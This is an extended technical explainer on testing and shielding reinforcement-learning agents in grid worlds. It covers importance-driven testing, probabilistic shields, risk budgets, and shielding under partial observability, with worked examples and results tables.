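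Curcio and colleagues also tested 25 publicly available policies for four simulated walking robots, and 19 failed. These failures are weaker evidence of danger than they seem, because a single violation is enough to fail. A policy that violates safety in 0.1% of scenarios would have a 63% chance of failing a test of 1,000 scenarios.

#### Rare failures

An error margin of 0.01 is too wide to be useful for an agent that fails once in 1,000 episodes, since estimates of 0 and 0.01 would both fall within it. A tester needs about 384,000 episodes to estimate a failure rate of 0.001 to within a tenth of its value, and about 384 million for a rate of one in a million.

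Searching for failures takes fewer episodes than waiting for them to occur. *Fuzzing* tools, for example, look for starting situations that make the agent fail. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) describes one such tool as *black-box*, meaning the tester sees how the agent and the environment interact but not how either works inside. Any failure the search finds is real, but if it finds none, the tester can't apply the bounds above, because the search didn't draw its episodes at random from those the agent will face.

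### Importance-driven testing

Most decisions in a grid world have no effect on safety. An agent far from lava can turn left or right without risk, while an agent beside it may have only one safe move. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler et al., 2024) presents importance-driven testing, which uses a model of the environment to find the decisions that matter for safety and examines those first. The method requires an MDP, a safety requirement with a threshold, and a deterministic policy that returns an action for any state.

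Let $\varphi$ be the safety condition, such as never entering lava. For every state $s$, the method computes a worst-case and a best-case probability that $\varphi$ holds:

$$e_{\text{pes}}(s) = \min_{\pi} P^{\pi}_s(\varphi), \qquad e_{\text{opt}}(s) = \max_{\pi} P^{\pi}_s(\varphi)$$

The pessimistic estimate $e_{\text{pes}}$ assumes that the agent makes the most dangerous choice wherever the method hasn't examined its decision, and the optimistic estimate $e_{\text{opt}}$ assumes the safest. The method then repeats these steps:

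1. Compute both estimates for every state.
2. Classify a state as safe if its pessimistic estimate meets the threshold, and as failing if even its optimistic estimate falls short.
3. Stop if the two estimates are close together in every state, or if the testing budget is used up.
4. Rank the states by how much a single decision there can matter.
5. Query the policy in the highest-ranked states, and delete from the model all the actions that it didn't choose there.

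The rank of a state is the difference between its best and worst actions, assuming the safest possible behavior afterward:

$$\text{rank}(s) = \max_{a,a'} \big(e_{\text{opt}}(s,a) - e_{\text{opt}}(s,a')\big)$$

Here $e_{\text{opt}}(s,a)$ is the best achievable probability of staying safe after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

#### A corridor with lava at one end

For example, suppose a corridor has 100 cells, with lava at the left end and a wall at the right end. In each cell the agent moves left or right, and it must never enter the lava. Before any query, the optimistic estimate is 1 in every cell because the agent might always move right, and the pessimistic estimate is 0 because it might always move left.

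Only the cell next to the lava has a rank above zero. There, only moving left is fatal, so the rank is 1. In every other cell, the agent can still avoid the lava after either move.

The method therefore queries the policy in the cell next to the lava. If the policy moves right, the method deletes "left" from that cell, which removes the only way into the lava from the model. The pessimistic estimate then rises to 1 in all 100 cells, so one query proves the whole corridor safe, whatever the policy does in the other 99 cells.

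If the policy moves left instead, that cell fails, and entering it is as bad as entering the lava. The cell to its right then gets rank 1, and the method queries it in the next round. The failing region grows to the right until the method finds a cell where the policy moves right. That cell and all the cells to its right are safe.

#### Why the worst case is a proof

The pessimistic estimate is the minimum over all policies that the remaining model allows. The tested policy is always one of them. In the queried states, it takes the action that the method kept, and in the other states it takes one of the actions that are still available. Its true probability of staying safe, $P^{\pi}_s(\varphi)$, therefore satisfies

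$$e_{\text{pes}}(s) \le P^{\pi}_s(\varphi) \le e_{\text{opt}}(s)$$

If the lower bound meets the threshold, the policy does too, whatever it does in the unexamined states. Deleting actions only reduces the number of policies to consider, so the lower bound cannot fall and the upper bound cannot rise. A state's classification therefore holds even if the budget runs out early. Once every state has been queried, the model is a Markov chain and both bounds equal the exact probability.

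Sometimes no query is needed. On the slippery strip from the previous section, an agent that steps onto the strip and keeps moving forward enters the lava with probability 0.298, while the detour is safe. If these are its only options, its probability of staying out of the lava is between 0.702 and 1. A requirement of at least 0.70 therefore holds whatever the policy does. For a requirement of at least 0.90, one query on the dry cell is enough to decide whether it holds.

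The proof doesn't depend on the ranking, which only affects how many queries the method needs. The ranking doesn't account for how likely the agent is to visit a state, so the method may query situations that never occur in practice.

The method doesn't cover stochastic policies. Each query returns only one action, and deleting the others would be wrong if the policy might choose one of them next time. Pranger and colleagues plan to extend the method to such policies.

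### The lava pool

Pranger and colleagues' main grid-world experiment used a MiniGrid room with 7 by 7 cells and four directions the agent can face, which gives 196 states. The room contains a pool of lava surrounded by slippery tiles. An agent that tries to move forward on a slippery tile succeeds with probability 3/9. Otherwise it slides to a tile beside it (1/9 for each side) or to a tile diagonally in front of it (2/9 for each side). The agent was required to avoid the lava with probability 1.

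Two policies were trained with DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and picks the one with the highest estimate. Both trained for 500,000 steps, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering lava. One policy started every episode in the same state, and the other started each episode in a random state.

For the fixed-start policy, the method classified all 196 states by querying the policy's decisions in 33 of them, over five rounds. It found 145 states safe and 51 failing. When Pranger and colleagues queried the states in random order instead, they had to examine almost all of them on average. For the random-start policy, one round was enough to verify every state in which safety was possible.

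The difference probably arises because an agent that always starts in the same place rarely visits other parts of the room, so it learns little about what to do there. Results on Racetrack also suggest this. But the experiment compared only one policy of each kind, so chance may have contributed to the difference.

The 196 states include those inside the lava, where every policy fails, so not all of the 51 failing states represent bad decisions. Some of the other failing states may be unreachable from the fixed starting state. If the agent will always start there, its failure probability from that state is more informative than the number of failing states.

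The requirement didn't include reaching the goal either. As Pranger and colleagues describe it, the agent slips only when it tries to move forward, so a policy that never moves would have passed in every state outside the lava.

Saving queries has little practical value on a grid this small. The 33 queries took 0.11 seconds out of a total of about 12. At that speed, querying all 196 states would take less than a second, and solving the resulting Markov chain would give the exact probabilities. The experiment is more useful as evidence that the method finds the right decisions.

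### Streets, drones and ski slopes

The same approach works for performance, with the best and worst expected reward in place of the two safety estimates. Pranger and colleagues modeled part of Barcelona as a MiniGrid room with 426 states, in which the agent has to reach the Sagrada Família within 100 steps and obey one-way streets. Only the decisions at crossings matter. For one policy, the method found several crossings where a wrong turn made the agent miss the deadline. Random test runs of that policy, with a budget of 2,000 queries, found failures from only about 13 starting states on average. The method proved another policy optimal from every state.

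Pranger and colleagues tested five existing policies on a drone task with 25,517 states, each policy for a different wind strength from 0.1 to 1.0. The drone had to avoid buildings and stay within a boundary with probability at least 0.95. The policies for wind strengths below 0.75 were safe in every state where safety was possible. The policy for 0.75 was unsafe in 15 states where a better policy would have been safe, and the policy for 1.0 was unsafe in 775 such states, or about 3% of the total.

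Random testing gave a less useful result. At strength 0.75, it produced 613 failed tests on average, but a failed test shows only that one run ended badly, not that the risk from that state is above 5% or that any policy could have avoided it. The model-based method determines both, and here it found only 15 states where the risk was due to the policy's own choices.

At the lowest wind strength, ranking the states cut the total time from 1,793 seconds to about 270. Queries took only 0.02 seconds in total, and most of the saving came from needing fewer rounds. When queries are this fast, a tester could probably save even more time by querying every state first and then solving the Markov chain once.

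#### Why the skiing result is not a proof

The largest test was the Atari game *Skiing*, with about 2.2 million states that record the skier's position, tilt and speed. The skier had to avoid hitting any trees or poles for 200 steps. Querying took about 36 of the 127 minutes, so there was more to gain from examining fewer states.

Pranger and colleagues grouped similar high-ranking states into clusters and tested a random 20% of each cluster by running the agent from those states for a number of steps. If any test failed, they classified the whole cluster as unsafe. Otherwise, they classified it as safe. With an average of 25 states per cluster, this reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five and the total time to 86 minutes. The agent avoided collisions as long as it didn't start too close to an obstacle.

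This version loses the guarantee because it classifies states as safe without examining them or bounding their risk. In a cluster of 25 states, the method tests five. If one state in the cluster is unsafe, the tests miss it with probability 20/25, or 80%. If five are unsafe, the tests miss all five with probability 29%. Five passed tests can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that 10 of the 25 states are unsafe. Pranger and colleagues rely on the assumption that the agent behaves alike in similar states. This is plausible for most states but may fail close to an obstacle, where a small difference in position decides whether the skier crashes.

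A wrong verdict on one cluster also affects the estimates for other states. After testing a cluster, the method treats its states as endpoints of the model and counts entering a "safe" cluster as staying safe. If that verdict is wrong, the pessimistic estimates for all the states that lead to the cluster may be too high to serve as lower bounds.

Clustering can also label safe states as unsafe, because one failed test marks every state in the cluster as unsafe. Larger clusters exaggerate the unsafe regions more, so the method needs extra tests around them. A cluster's label therefore doesn't prove whether an individual state is safe or unsafe.

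## Can unsafe actions be blocked while the agent learns and acts?

Checking a policy after training cannot prevent accidents during training, and if the check fails, the developer still has an unsafe agent. A *shield* applies the same kind of calculation to each action just before the agent takes it, and blocks or replaces any action whose computed risk is too high.

Researchers began to use shields in reinforcement learning around 2018. Classical shields block every action that could lead to a violation, even an unlikely one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) used probabilistic model checking instead, which lets a shield allow actions with a small risk.

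### The risk of an action

Let $V(s)$ be the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from state $s$. The risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \text{Tr}(s,a,s')\,V(s')$$

An action's risk is the probability of a violation if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most a threshold δ.

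The shield measures an action's risk under the safest possible behavior afterward, because using the worst possible behavior would make the shield useless. An agent in a lava room can nearly always walk into the lava later, so almost every action would have a risk of 1.

In a standard MiniGrid lava room without noise, the agent can always stay put, so $V$ is 0 everywhere outside the lava. Moving forward into lava has a risk of 1, and every other action has a risk of 0. A shield for this room is equivalent to the rule "do not move forward into lava", which a programmer could write without a model checker.

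Computing the risk is worthwhile when an action may not have its intended effect. With MiniGrid's Stochastic Action wrapper, for example, an agent facing lava has at least a one in 60 chance of walking into it, whatever action it chooses. A shield with a threshold of 0.01 therefore tries to keep the agent from turning toward adjacent lava.

A shield can also trap the agent. In the three-by-three room with one slippery tile, any attempt to leave that tile has at least a 0.1 probability of sliding the agent into lava. Stepping onto the tile has a risk of 0, because the agent could stay there forever. With a threshold of 0.01, the shield lets the agent onto the tile and then blocks every move off it, so the agent turns on the spot until time runs out. Adding the goal to the requirement prevents this. If the agent must reach the goal without touching lava, stepping onto the tile has a risk of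 0.1, so the shield blocks that step.

#### How far ahead to look

In some environments no state is completely safe, so the agent will eventually have an accident whatever it does. Without a deadline, $V$ is then 1 everywhere, so no action meets any useful threshold. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an overview by several of the researchers behind Tempest, therefore recommends a finite horizon, such as the length of the mission or the expected battery life.

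A shield with a short horizon can miss dangers beyond it. If a car can no longer stop but will hit the wall only after 20 steps, a shield that looks 15 steps ahead gives every action a risk of 0.

### Limiting the choice or replacing it

A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of allowed actions, and the agent then chooses one of them. The learning algorithm has to support such a list, usually by setting the probability of every forbidden action to zero. Some versions of PPO and DQN have this feature.

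A *post-shield* lets the agent choose an action and replaces it if it is too risky. This works with any learning algorithm, but it can distort what the agent learns. Suppose the agent tries to walk into lava, the shield makes it turn left instead, and it then reaches the goal. If the algorithm credits the reward to "forward", the agent learns to walk into lava. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by crediting the action the agent carried out.

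The action that replaces a blocked one also matters. Pranger and Könighofer let the user choose a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the allowed action that the agent ranks highest. The last option changes the agent's behavior least, but it requires an algorithm that ranks the actions.

With either type of shield, the agent may reach a state where no action meets the threshold. Suppose an action has a 0.02 probability of sliding the agent onto a tile where even the best move ends in lava with probability 0.4. Its risk is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008, so a shield with a threshold of 0.01 allows it. If the agent does slide, every available action exceeds the threshold. Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield then allows only the least risky actions, but even these have a risk of 0.4, which is 40 times the threshold.

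### Two rooms in MiniGridSafe

Pranger and Könighofer built tempestpy, a Python library that connects Tempest to ordinary training code. Before training, the library computes the risk of every action in every state and stores the results, so changing the threshold later doesn't require recomputing them. During training, a wrapper looks up the current state and passes the list of allowed actions to the agent.

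They also added sound algorithms for stochastic games to Tempest, which previously had such algorithms only for MDPs. Without them, a shield could underestimate a risk and allow dangerous actions.

The experiments compare agents trained with and without a pre-shield. Each result is averaged over five training runs, and the plots show the reward and the accumulated number of violations.

#### The slippery cliff

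The slippery cliff is the lava room described earlier, where tilted tiles make the agent slip north or south with probability 0.1. Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001.

Both shields made the agent keep a minimum distance from the lava. Roughly, it takes one slip to fall in from one tile away, two slips in a row from two tiles away, and three from three tiles away. The probabilities are about 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, so a lower threshold requires a greater distance.

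With either shield, the agents earned a high reward early in training and had few accidents, while the unshielded agents kept falling in throughout training. Pranger and Könighofer do not give exact counts for the shielded agents' accidents. Some are expected because both thresholds are above zero.

#### The patrolling adversary

In the other room, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught and −0.01 for each step. The shield had a threshold of 0, so it allowed only actions after which the agent could still avoid capture no matter what the adversary did.

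The shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. The unshielded agents did not learn to avoid it effectively. Their reward stayed low, and the number of times they were caught rose steadily throughout training.

The shield assumes a hostile adversary, although the adversary only follows a fixed patrol route. The agent could still reach the goal under this assumption, but in a narrow corridor the shield might never let the agent pass.

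#### What the comparison leaves open

The shield contains an exact model of the room, so it gave the shielded agents information that the unshielded agents had to learn from experience. The results therefore support using a model when one is available, but they don't show that shielding is better than other ways of using the same model. Each model matched its room, so the experiments also provide no evidence about shields with inaccurate models.

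Five runs in each of two small rooms are enough to show a large difference, but not to measure how often a shielded agent fails. Tempest may not be able to handle larger rooms because it lists every state individually, a limitation that Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge.

Experiments with simulated drones suggest that how much shielding helps learning varies. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a grid where a drone delivers a package while another drone tries to hit it. The shielded agent never crashed. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but it took much longer and crashed along the way.

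In a second grid, wind pushed the drone off course with probability 0.05, and the shields looked 20 steps ahead. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. Agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded agent. With a threshold of 0, the agent flew around a building instead of passing between two buildings, and its final reward was lower. Tolerating a small risk therefore improved task performance compared with tolerating none, but it allowed some crashes.

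### Why small risks add up

Suppose an action has a 0.01 probability of dropping the agent into lava and otherwise returns it to safe floor. A shield with a threshold of 0.01 allows it. If the agent survives, it is back in the same state, and the shield allows the action again. An agent that does this 100 times has an accident with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.634$$

The threshold limits the risk of each action, but not the total risk. In the formula for risk, $V$ is based on the agent acting as safely as possible after the current action, but the shield doesn't make it do so.

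We can work out how much total risk a threshold permits. Treat lava as a final state with $V = 1$. The risk of an action is the expected value of $V$ in the next state, so the changes in $V$ add up over $T$ steps:

$$P(\text{lava within } T \text{ steps}) \le E[V(s_T)] = V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} E\big[\text{risk}(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big] \le V(s_0) + T\delta$$

Here $V$ has no deadline. Each term in the sum is at most δ when the shield finds an allowed action. If no action is allowed, the shield falls back on the least risky one and the term is 0, because that action's risk equals $V(s_t)$.

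For an agent that starts in a state with $V = 0$, a threshold of 0.001 guarantees a total risk of at most 10% over 100 steps. A threshold of 0.01 gives a bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing. A threshold of 0 gives a bound of 0, so the shield in the adversary room guarantees safety for the whole run, provided the agent starts where escape is always possible.

A developer who wants a total risk of at most 1% over 100 steps could set the threshold to 0.0001. But this would block an action with a risk of 0.005, even if the agent needed it only once and took no other risks.

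Shields usually allow any action after which the agent can still meet the safety requirement. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defends this rule with an example in which the requirement allows a total risk of 0.1 within four steps, and the agent can meet it by taking a certain risky action at most once. A shield that tracks past risks would block the action after its first use, even though the agent had survived and was no longer in danger. The paper calls such shields conservative and hard to compute, but acknowledges that under the usual rule an agent may take the risky action at every step and violate the requirement.

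Whether this is acceptable depends on what the threshold limits. If it limits the risk of each decision, the risks the agent took earlier don't matter. If it limits the risk of a whole mission, as when a regulator allows one accident in 100 missions, the shield has to keep track of them.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield for environments whose transition probabilities are known only as ranges. It computes each action's risk from the worst values in those ranges, which protects against errors in the model. But it ignores the risk from earlier actions, so small risks can still add up.

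### Giving the agent a risk budget

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) limits the total probability of a violation by adding a number, $q$, to the state. Here $q$ is the probability of a violation that the agent may still risk. It starts at $p$, the limit for the whole run.

Whenever the agent acts, it also decides how much budget $q'(s')$ it will have in each possible next state. Its choices must satisfy two conditions:

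$$\sum_{s'} \text{Tr}(s,a,s')\,q'(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q'(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

The average budget after the action can't be higher than the current one. The budget in each possible next state $s'$ also has to be at least $\beta(s')$, an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk $V(s')$. Without this condition, the agent could end up in a state where even the safest behavior has a risk above its budget.

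These conditions limit the total risk because the budget starts at $p$ and can't increase on average. In lava, $\beta$ is 1, so every run that enters lava ends with a budget of 1. If the probability of this were above $p$, the average budget would be too, which the first condition rules out.

In the example of the repeated action, let the total limit be 0.05. The first attempt leads to lava with probability 0.01, and this outcome needs a budget of 1. The budget left after surviving is therefore at most

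$$\frac{0.05 - 0.01}{0.99} \approx 0.0404$$

After five attempts, about 0.001 is left, too little for a sixth. The method allows random mixtures of actions, so the agent may still take the action with a probability of about 10% and do something safe otherwise. An ordinary shield with a threshold of 0.01 would have allowed the action every time.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, if $\beta$ is exact, the best policy with a budget earns as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit in the original environment. If $\beta$ is approximate, the lost reward shrinks to zero as the approximation improves, provided some policy is strictly safer than the limit requires.

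The guarantee requires a finite MDP and knowledge of every transition probability that affects safety, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call a strong assumption. They compute $\beta$ with interval iteration, which gives the upper bound they need. *Probabilistic Shielding*, a documentation page for software implementing the method, states that the environment must supply these probabilities to the shield. MiniGrid doesn't supply them on its own.

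#### Experiments on bridges and in Pacman

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method in six environments. They compared agents trained using PPO and the shield with agents trained using plain PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, and CPO (constrained policy optimization). The last two algorithms learn to respect a safety limit without a model of the environment.

Two of the environments are versions of Bridge Crossing, a 20 by 20 grid with lava where each move goes in a random wrong direction with probability 0.04. The total risk over an episode of up to 600 steps must not exceed 0.01. A single step with lava on one side already exceeds this limit, since it leads into the lava with probability 0.04/3, or about 0.013.

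In all six environments, the shielded agents stayed within the limit during training and testing. In the grid worlds with a single goal, they reached or nearly reached the highest possible reward. They usually learned slightly more slowly than plain PPO, and much more slowly in Bridge Crossing, where plain PPO went straight to the goal regardless of the risk, while the shielded agents had to find the bridge in one version and a way around the lava in the other. All of the shielded agents converged within 100,000 training steps.

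PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to learn the safety limit but earned less reward than the shielded agents. As in MiniGridSafe, the comparison favors the shield because only the shield had the transition probabilities.

The largest environment was a version of Pacman with one ghost and more than 100,000 states in the safety model. This model leaves out the coins because they affect the reward but not whether the ghost catches the agent. Tracking which coins are left would require far more states.

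*ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) adapts the idea to environments whose transition probabilities are unknown. The agent learns to estimate future harm from experience. The guarantee is weaker because the limit on expected harm during training depends on how accurate this estimate is.

### Safety and freedom cannot both be complete

A good shield should make every agent safe and never interfere with an agent that is already safe. Classical shields do both when the allowed risk is zero. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield cannot always do both when the allowed risk is strictly between 0 and 1.

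The proof needs only five states, which we can picture as a small building. The agent slides into a left or right chamber with equal probability. Each chamber has a safe exit and a pool of lava, and the total probability of entering lava must be at most 0.5.

An agent that steps into lava in only one of the two chambers meets the limit on the probability of entering lava. An agent that does so in both chambers enters lava with probability 1, which exceeds the limit. Suppose an agent is in the left chamber and about to step into lava. If the shield blocks the step, it may interfere with an agent that would have been safe in the right chamber and so would have met the limit. If the shield allows the step, it has to block the same step in the right chamber, and then it interferes with an agent that enters lava only there. The shield has information only about the current run, which doesn't show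 what the agent would have done in the other chamber.

The agents with a risk budget avoid this problem because they must divide their budget between the two chambers before sliding. With a total of 0.5, an agent can assign 1 to the left chamber and 0 to the right, or the other way around, but not 1 to both. The drawback is that the agent has to learn to manage a budget, whereas Heck and colleagues want shields that work with any existing agent.

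#### Shields that give up part of one guarantee

Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. Their *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible in every situation that didn't occur. It never interferes with a safe agent, but some agents can remain unsafe under it. If the limit were 0.05, it would stop the repeated action with risk 0.01 after five attempts, because all the risk lies along a single path. In the building, it would allow the step into lava in both chambers.

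The *pessimistic* shield uses worst-case assumptions about situations that didn't occur. It guarantees safety, but it blocks the step in both chambers. In the experiments, it was about as restrictive as a classical shield that tolerates no risk.

A *saturated* shield is safe and can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the building, one saturated shield permits the step into lava only in the left chamber, and another only in the right. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but they have no general algorithm for finding one, so they build shields that approach saturation. They start with the most cautious shield and go through a log of the agent's past choices, permitting each choice if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit.

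The result depends on the order of the steps in the log. If the step in the left chamber comes first, the shield allows it and blocks the one in the right chamber.

A shield can also grow while the agent is running, but only between episodes. If it grew during an episode, it could permit the step in whichever chamber the agent slides into. Each decision would look safe, but the agent would always enter lava.

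#### Measuring the compromises

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery 5 by 3 corridor with a pit, two drone delivery tasks and a battery management task. The table shows some results for one of the agents, a greedy one that maximized reward without regard for safety. Each entry for a shield gives the failure probability, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The per-action shield limits how much each choice may raise the risk. The shield built from a log used one million steps of the agent's behavior.

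| Task | Allowed risk | No shield | Classical | Per-action | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% |
| Battery | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.050, 85% |
| Small drone grid | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.200, 66% |
| Large drone grid | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.200, 74% |

The per-action shield often blocked either almost every action or none. In the battery task and the small drone grid, it let the agent exceed the limit as if there were no shield. The shield built from a log always kept the agent within the limit and usually allowed more actions than the classical shield.

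In the large drone grid, however, the per-action shield was safer and also allowed more choices. A simple rule can therefore work well in a particular environment, but confirming that it does requires a separate check. The share of allowed choices does not measure how well the agent performs its task.

The more permissive shields need enough relevant data. When an agent acted at random in the small drone grid, the shield was no more permissive than the classical one even after a million steps. This is probably because each permission applies only to one exact history, and a random agent rarely repeats a history. A version that looks only at the current state allowed 81% of the choices instead of 72% when the limit was 0.2.

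The largest model had about 87,000 states, and even the shield that grows between episodes handled at least 700 decisions per second in every task. The shields used less than 500 MB of extra memory. Like the risk-budget method, they require a known MDP.

### Shielding compared with checking the finished policy

Checking a finished policy gives the failure probability of that policy only, so the developer has to repeat the check if the agent continues to learn. A shield with a guarantee on the total risk covers every agent that uses it, including one that is still learning. But the guarantee gives only an upper limit, and the actual risk may be much lower.

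The guarantee also applies only while the shield is running. An agent trained with a pre-shield never carries out the forbidden actions, so it doesn't learn from their consequences. If the developer removes the shield after training, the network may choose the forbidden actions. Pranger and Könighofer's results are for agents with the shield in place and do not show how safe the networks are without it.

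Both methods depend on an accurate model, but a shield also has to identify the current state correctly every time the agent acts. Outside MiniGridSafe, a tempestpy user has to write the function that translates the agent's observation into a state of the model. If this function gives the wrong cell for the agent, the shield looks up the wrong cell's risks. If the agent sees only part of the room, its observation may not contain enough information to identify the state.

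A developer can use both methods, because an agent and its shield together form a policy. Heck and colleagues obtained most of the failure probabilities for their shielded agents by building the Markov chain of the combined policy and checking it. The same check on the slippery cliff agents would give their total probability of falling into the lava, which neither the threshold nor the training curves provide.

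## What happens when the grid is large, partly hidden or different each time?

The exact method works for a policy that depends only on the current state, in one fixed room with few enough states to list. Many MiniGrid tasks break at least one of these conditions. The agent sees only 7 by 7 cells and may need to remember what it saw earlier, the room changes between episodes, and a few moving balls can produce millions of states.

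Methods exist for each of these obstacles, but they give different kinds of guarantees. An *exact* result is the true probability in the model, up to a small numerical error. A *conservative* result may overstate the true risk but never understates it. A *statistical* result comes from samples and holds with a stated confidence, such as 95%.

### When two states look the same

The standard model for an agent with a limited view is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), which is an MDP with an added rule for what the agent observes in each state.

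Suppose a room consists of a corridor more than seven cells long. The agent starts at the west end, facing a wall that is green or blue with equal probability. The east end has one exit on the left and one on the right, and the agent can't see around either corner. If the wall is green, the left exit leads to the goal and the right exit leads to a tilted tile that slides the agent into lava. If the wall is blue, it is the other way around.

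At the east end, the green and the blue room look identical. A memoryless agent therefore chooses the left exit with the same probability $p$ in both. It dies with probability $1-p$ in the green room and $p$ in the blue one. If it always leaves through one of the exits, its overall risk is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

No amount of training can lower this risk.

An exact check of this agent is still possible despite its limited view, because a program can convert each state into the view the network takes as input. But comparing the agent with the best possible policy becomes misleading, because a model checker searches for a policy that can use the whole state, including the color of the wall. The policy it finds always reaches the goal, which no memoryless agent with this view could do.

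### Memory as part of the state

An agent that remembers whether the wall was green or blue always picks the correct exit. Its choice depends on its memory as well as its view, so each state of the Markov chain has to include the memory.

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this for *finite-state controllers*, policies whose memory has a fixed number of settings. Let $\delta(a \mid n, z)$ be the probability that the controller picks action $a$ when its memory is in setting $n$ and it observes $z$, and let $\eta(n' \mid n, z)$ be the probability that its memory then changes to $n'$. The chain moves from state $s$ with memory $n$ to state $s'$ with memory $n'$ with probability

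$$\eta(n' \mid n, z)\,\sum_{a} \delta(a \mid n, z)\,\text{Tr}(s, a, s')$$

where $z$ is the observation in $s$. A memory with three settings at most triples the number of states, and the result is still exact.

Most trained agents with memory use a *recurrent* neural network instead, which stores its memory as real numbers and updates them at every step. Each history can produce different numbers, so the list of states may be infinite. A deadline makes the list finite, but it is usually still long. With three actions, there are $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, possible action sequences of 20 steps. A deterministic agent in a fixed room without noise is the exception, because a single run shows whether it fails.

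Marzari and colleagues list recurrent policies as an open challenge. A verifier can enclose the policy's memory values in ranges, but these ranges also contain values that no real history produces, so the verifier may report a failure that can't happen.

Hudák and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the network with a small controller. They train a recurrent network with PPO, record its behavior, and build the controller to imitate it. One of their two methods treats histories as the same if the network behaves the same way after them. The other trains a second network whose memory has a fixed number of possible settings. Storm then computes the controller's exact performance.

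The table shows the probability of success in three of their tasks using the second method, averaged over ten training runs. SAYNT is an established program that computes controllers directly from the model.

| Task | States | Network (estimated) | Controller (verified) | SAYNT (verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
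| Drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The controllers needed only three memory settings on average. SAYNT did better on one of the smaller tasks, which involves collecting rocks.

The verified probability applies to the controller, not the network it imitates, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the controller. In the drone task, using the controller instead of the network lowers the success rate by about three percentage points, which would be a large loss if the requirement allowed failure in only 1% of episodes.

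### Shielding an agent that cannot see everything

A shield also has to identify the current state. Pranger and Könighofer require a translation function to do this, but it fails at the east end of the corridor because the observation there fits both the green room and the blue room.

Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, solve this by tracking every state the agent could be in. They call this set the *belief support*. After an action $a$ and an observation $z$, the set $B$ becomes

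$$B' = \{\, s' : \text{Tr}(s,a,s') > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B, \text{ and } s' \text{ can produce } z \,\}$$

The shield allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, it can still avoid every bad state with certainty and reach its target with probability 1.

In the corridor, an agent that has seen the green wall has only states of the green room in its belief support, so the shield allows only the left exit. If the agent starts in the middle of the corridor and hasn't seen the wall, its belief support includes states of both rooms. The shield then blocks both exits, and the agent has to go back and look. Something similar happened in *Evade*, one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, where the agent has to reach a door without being caught by a robot. At one point the shield blocked the moves south and east, and the agent used an action that scans the whole grid.

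To build this kind of shield, a modeler needs to know which transitions are possible but not their probabilities, such as how likely the agent is to slip on a tile. If the model includes some transitions that can't happen, the agent still avoids every bad state, though the shield may be stricter than necessary.

The guarantee is conservative because the shield treats a tiny risk of death the same as certain death. In *Evade*, it blocked moves with only a very low probability of a collision and barely improved the agent's reward.

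Carr and colleagues trained agents on six grid tasks for 5,000 episodes, with at most one safety violation per episode. In some runs they switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes, either all at once or by applying it less and less often. The table shows the average number of violations across the six tasks.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
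| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

Phasing the shield out lets the agent try actions the shield would have blocked while it still has some protection, and this removed nearly all the violations. Five violations remained, so the agent has no safety guarantee once the shield is gone. Giving an unshielded agent the belief support as an extra input did not make it safe either.

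#### Splitting the room into parts

The main difficulty with this approach is the number of possible belief supports, which is $2^n - 1$ for a model with $n$ states. One layout of the smallest Lava Gap room has 28 combinations of cell and direction, which gives about 268 million possible belief supports, although most of them never occur.

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the room into parts, such as quadrants, and computes a shield for each. The agent may take an action only if all the shields allow it. Each part also includes the cells just beyond its border, so its shield can block a step into lava on the other side. The combined shield still guarantees that the agent never enters a bad state, but it may block more actions than one computed for the whole room at once. The researchers chose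 the parts by hand.

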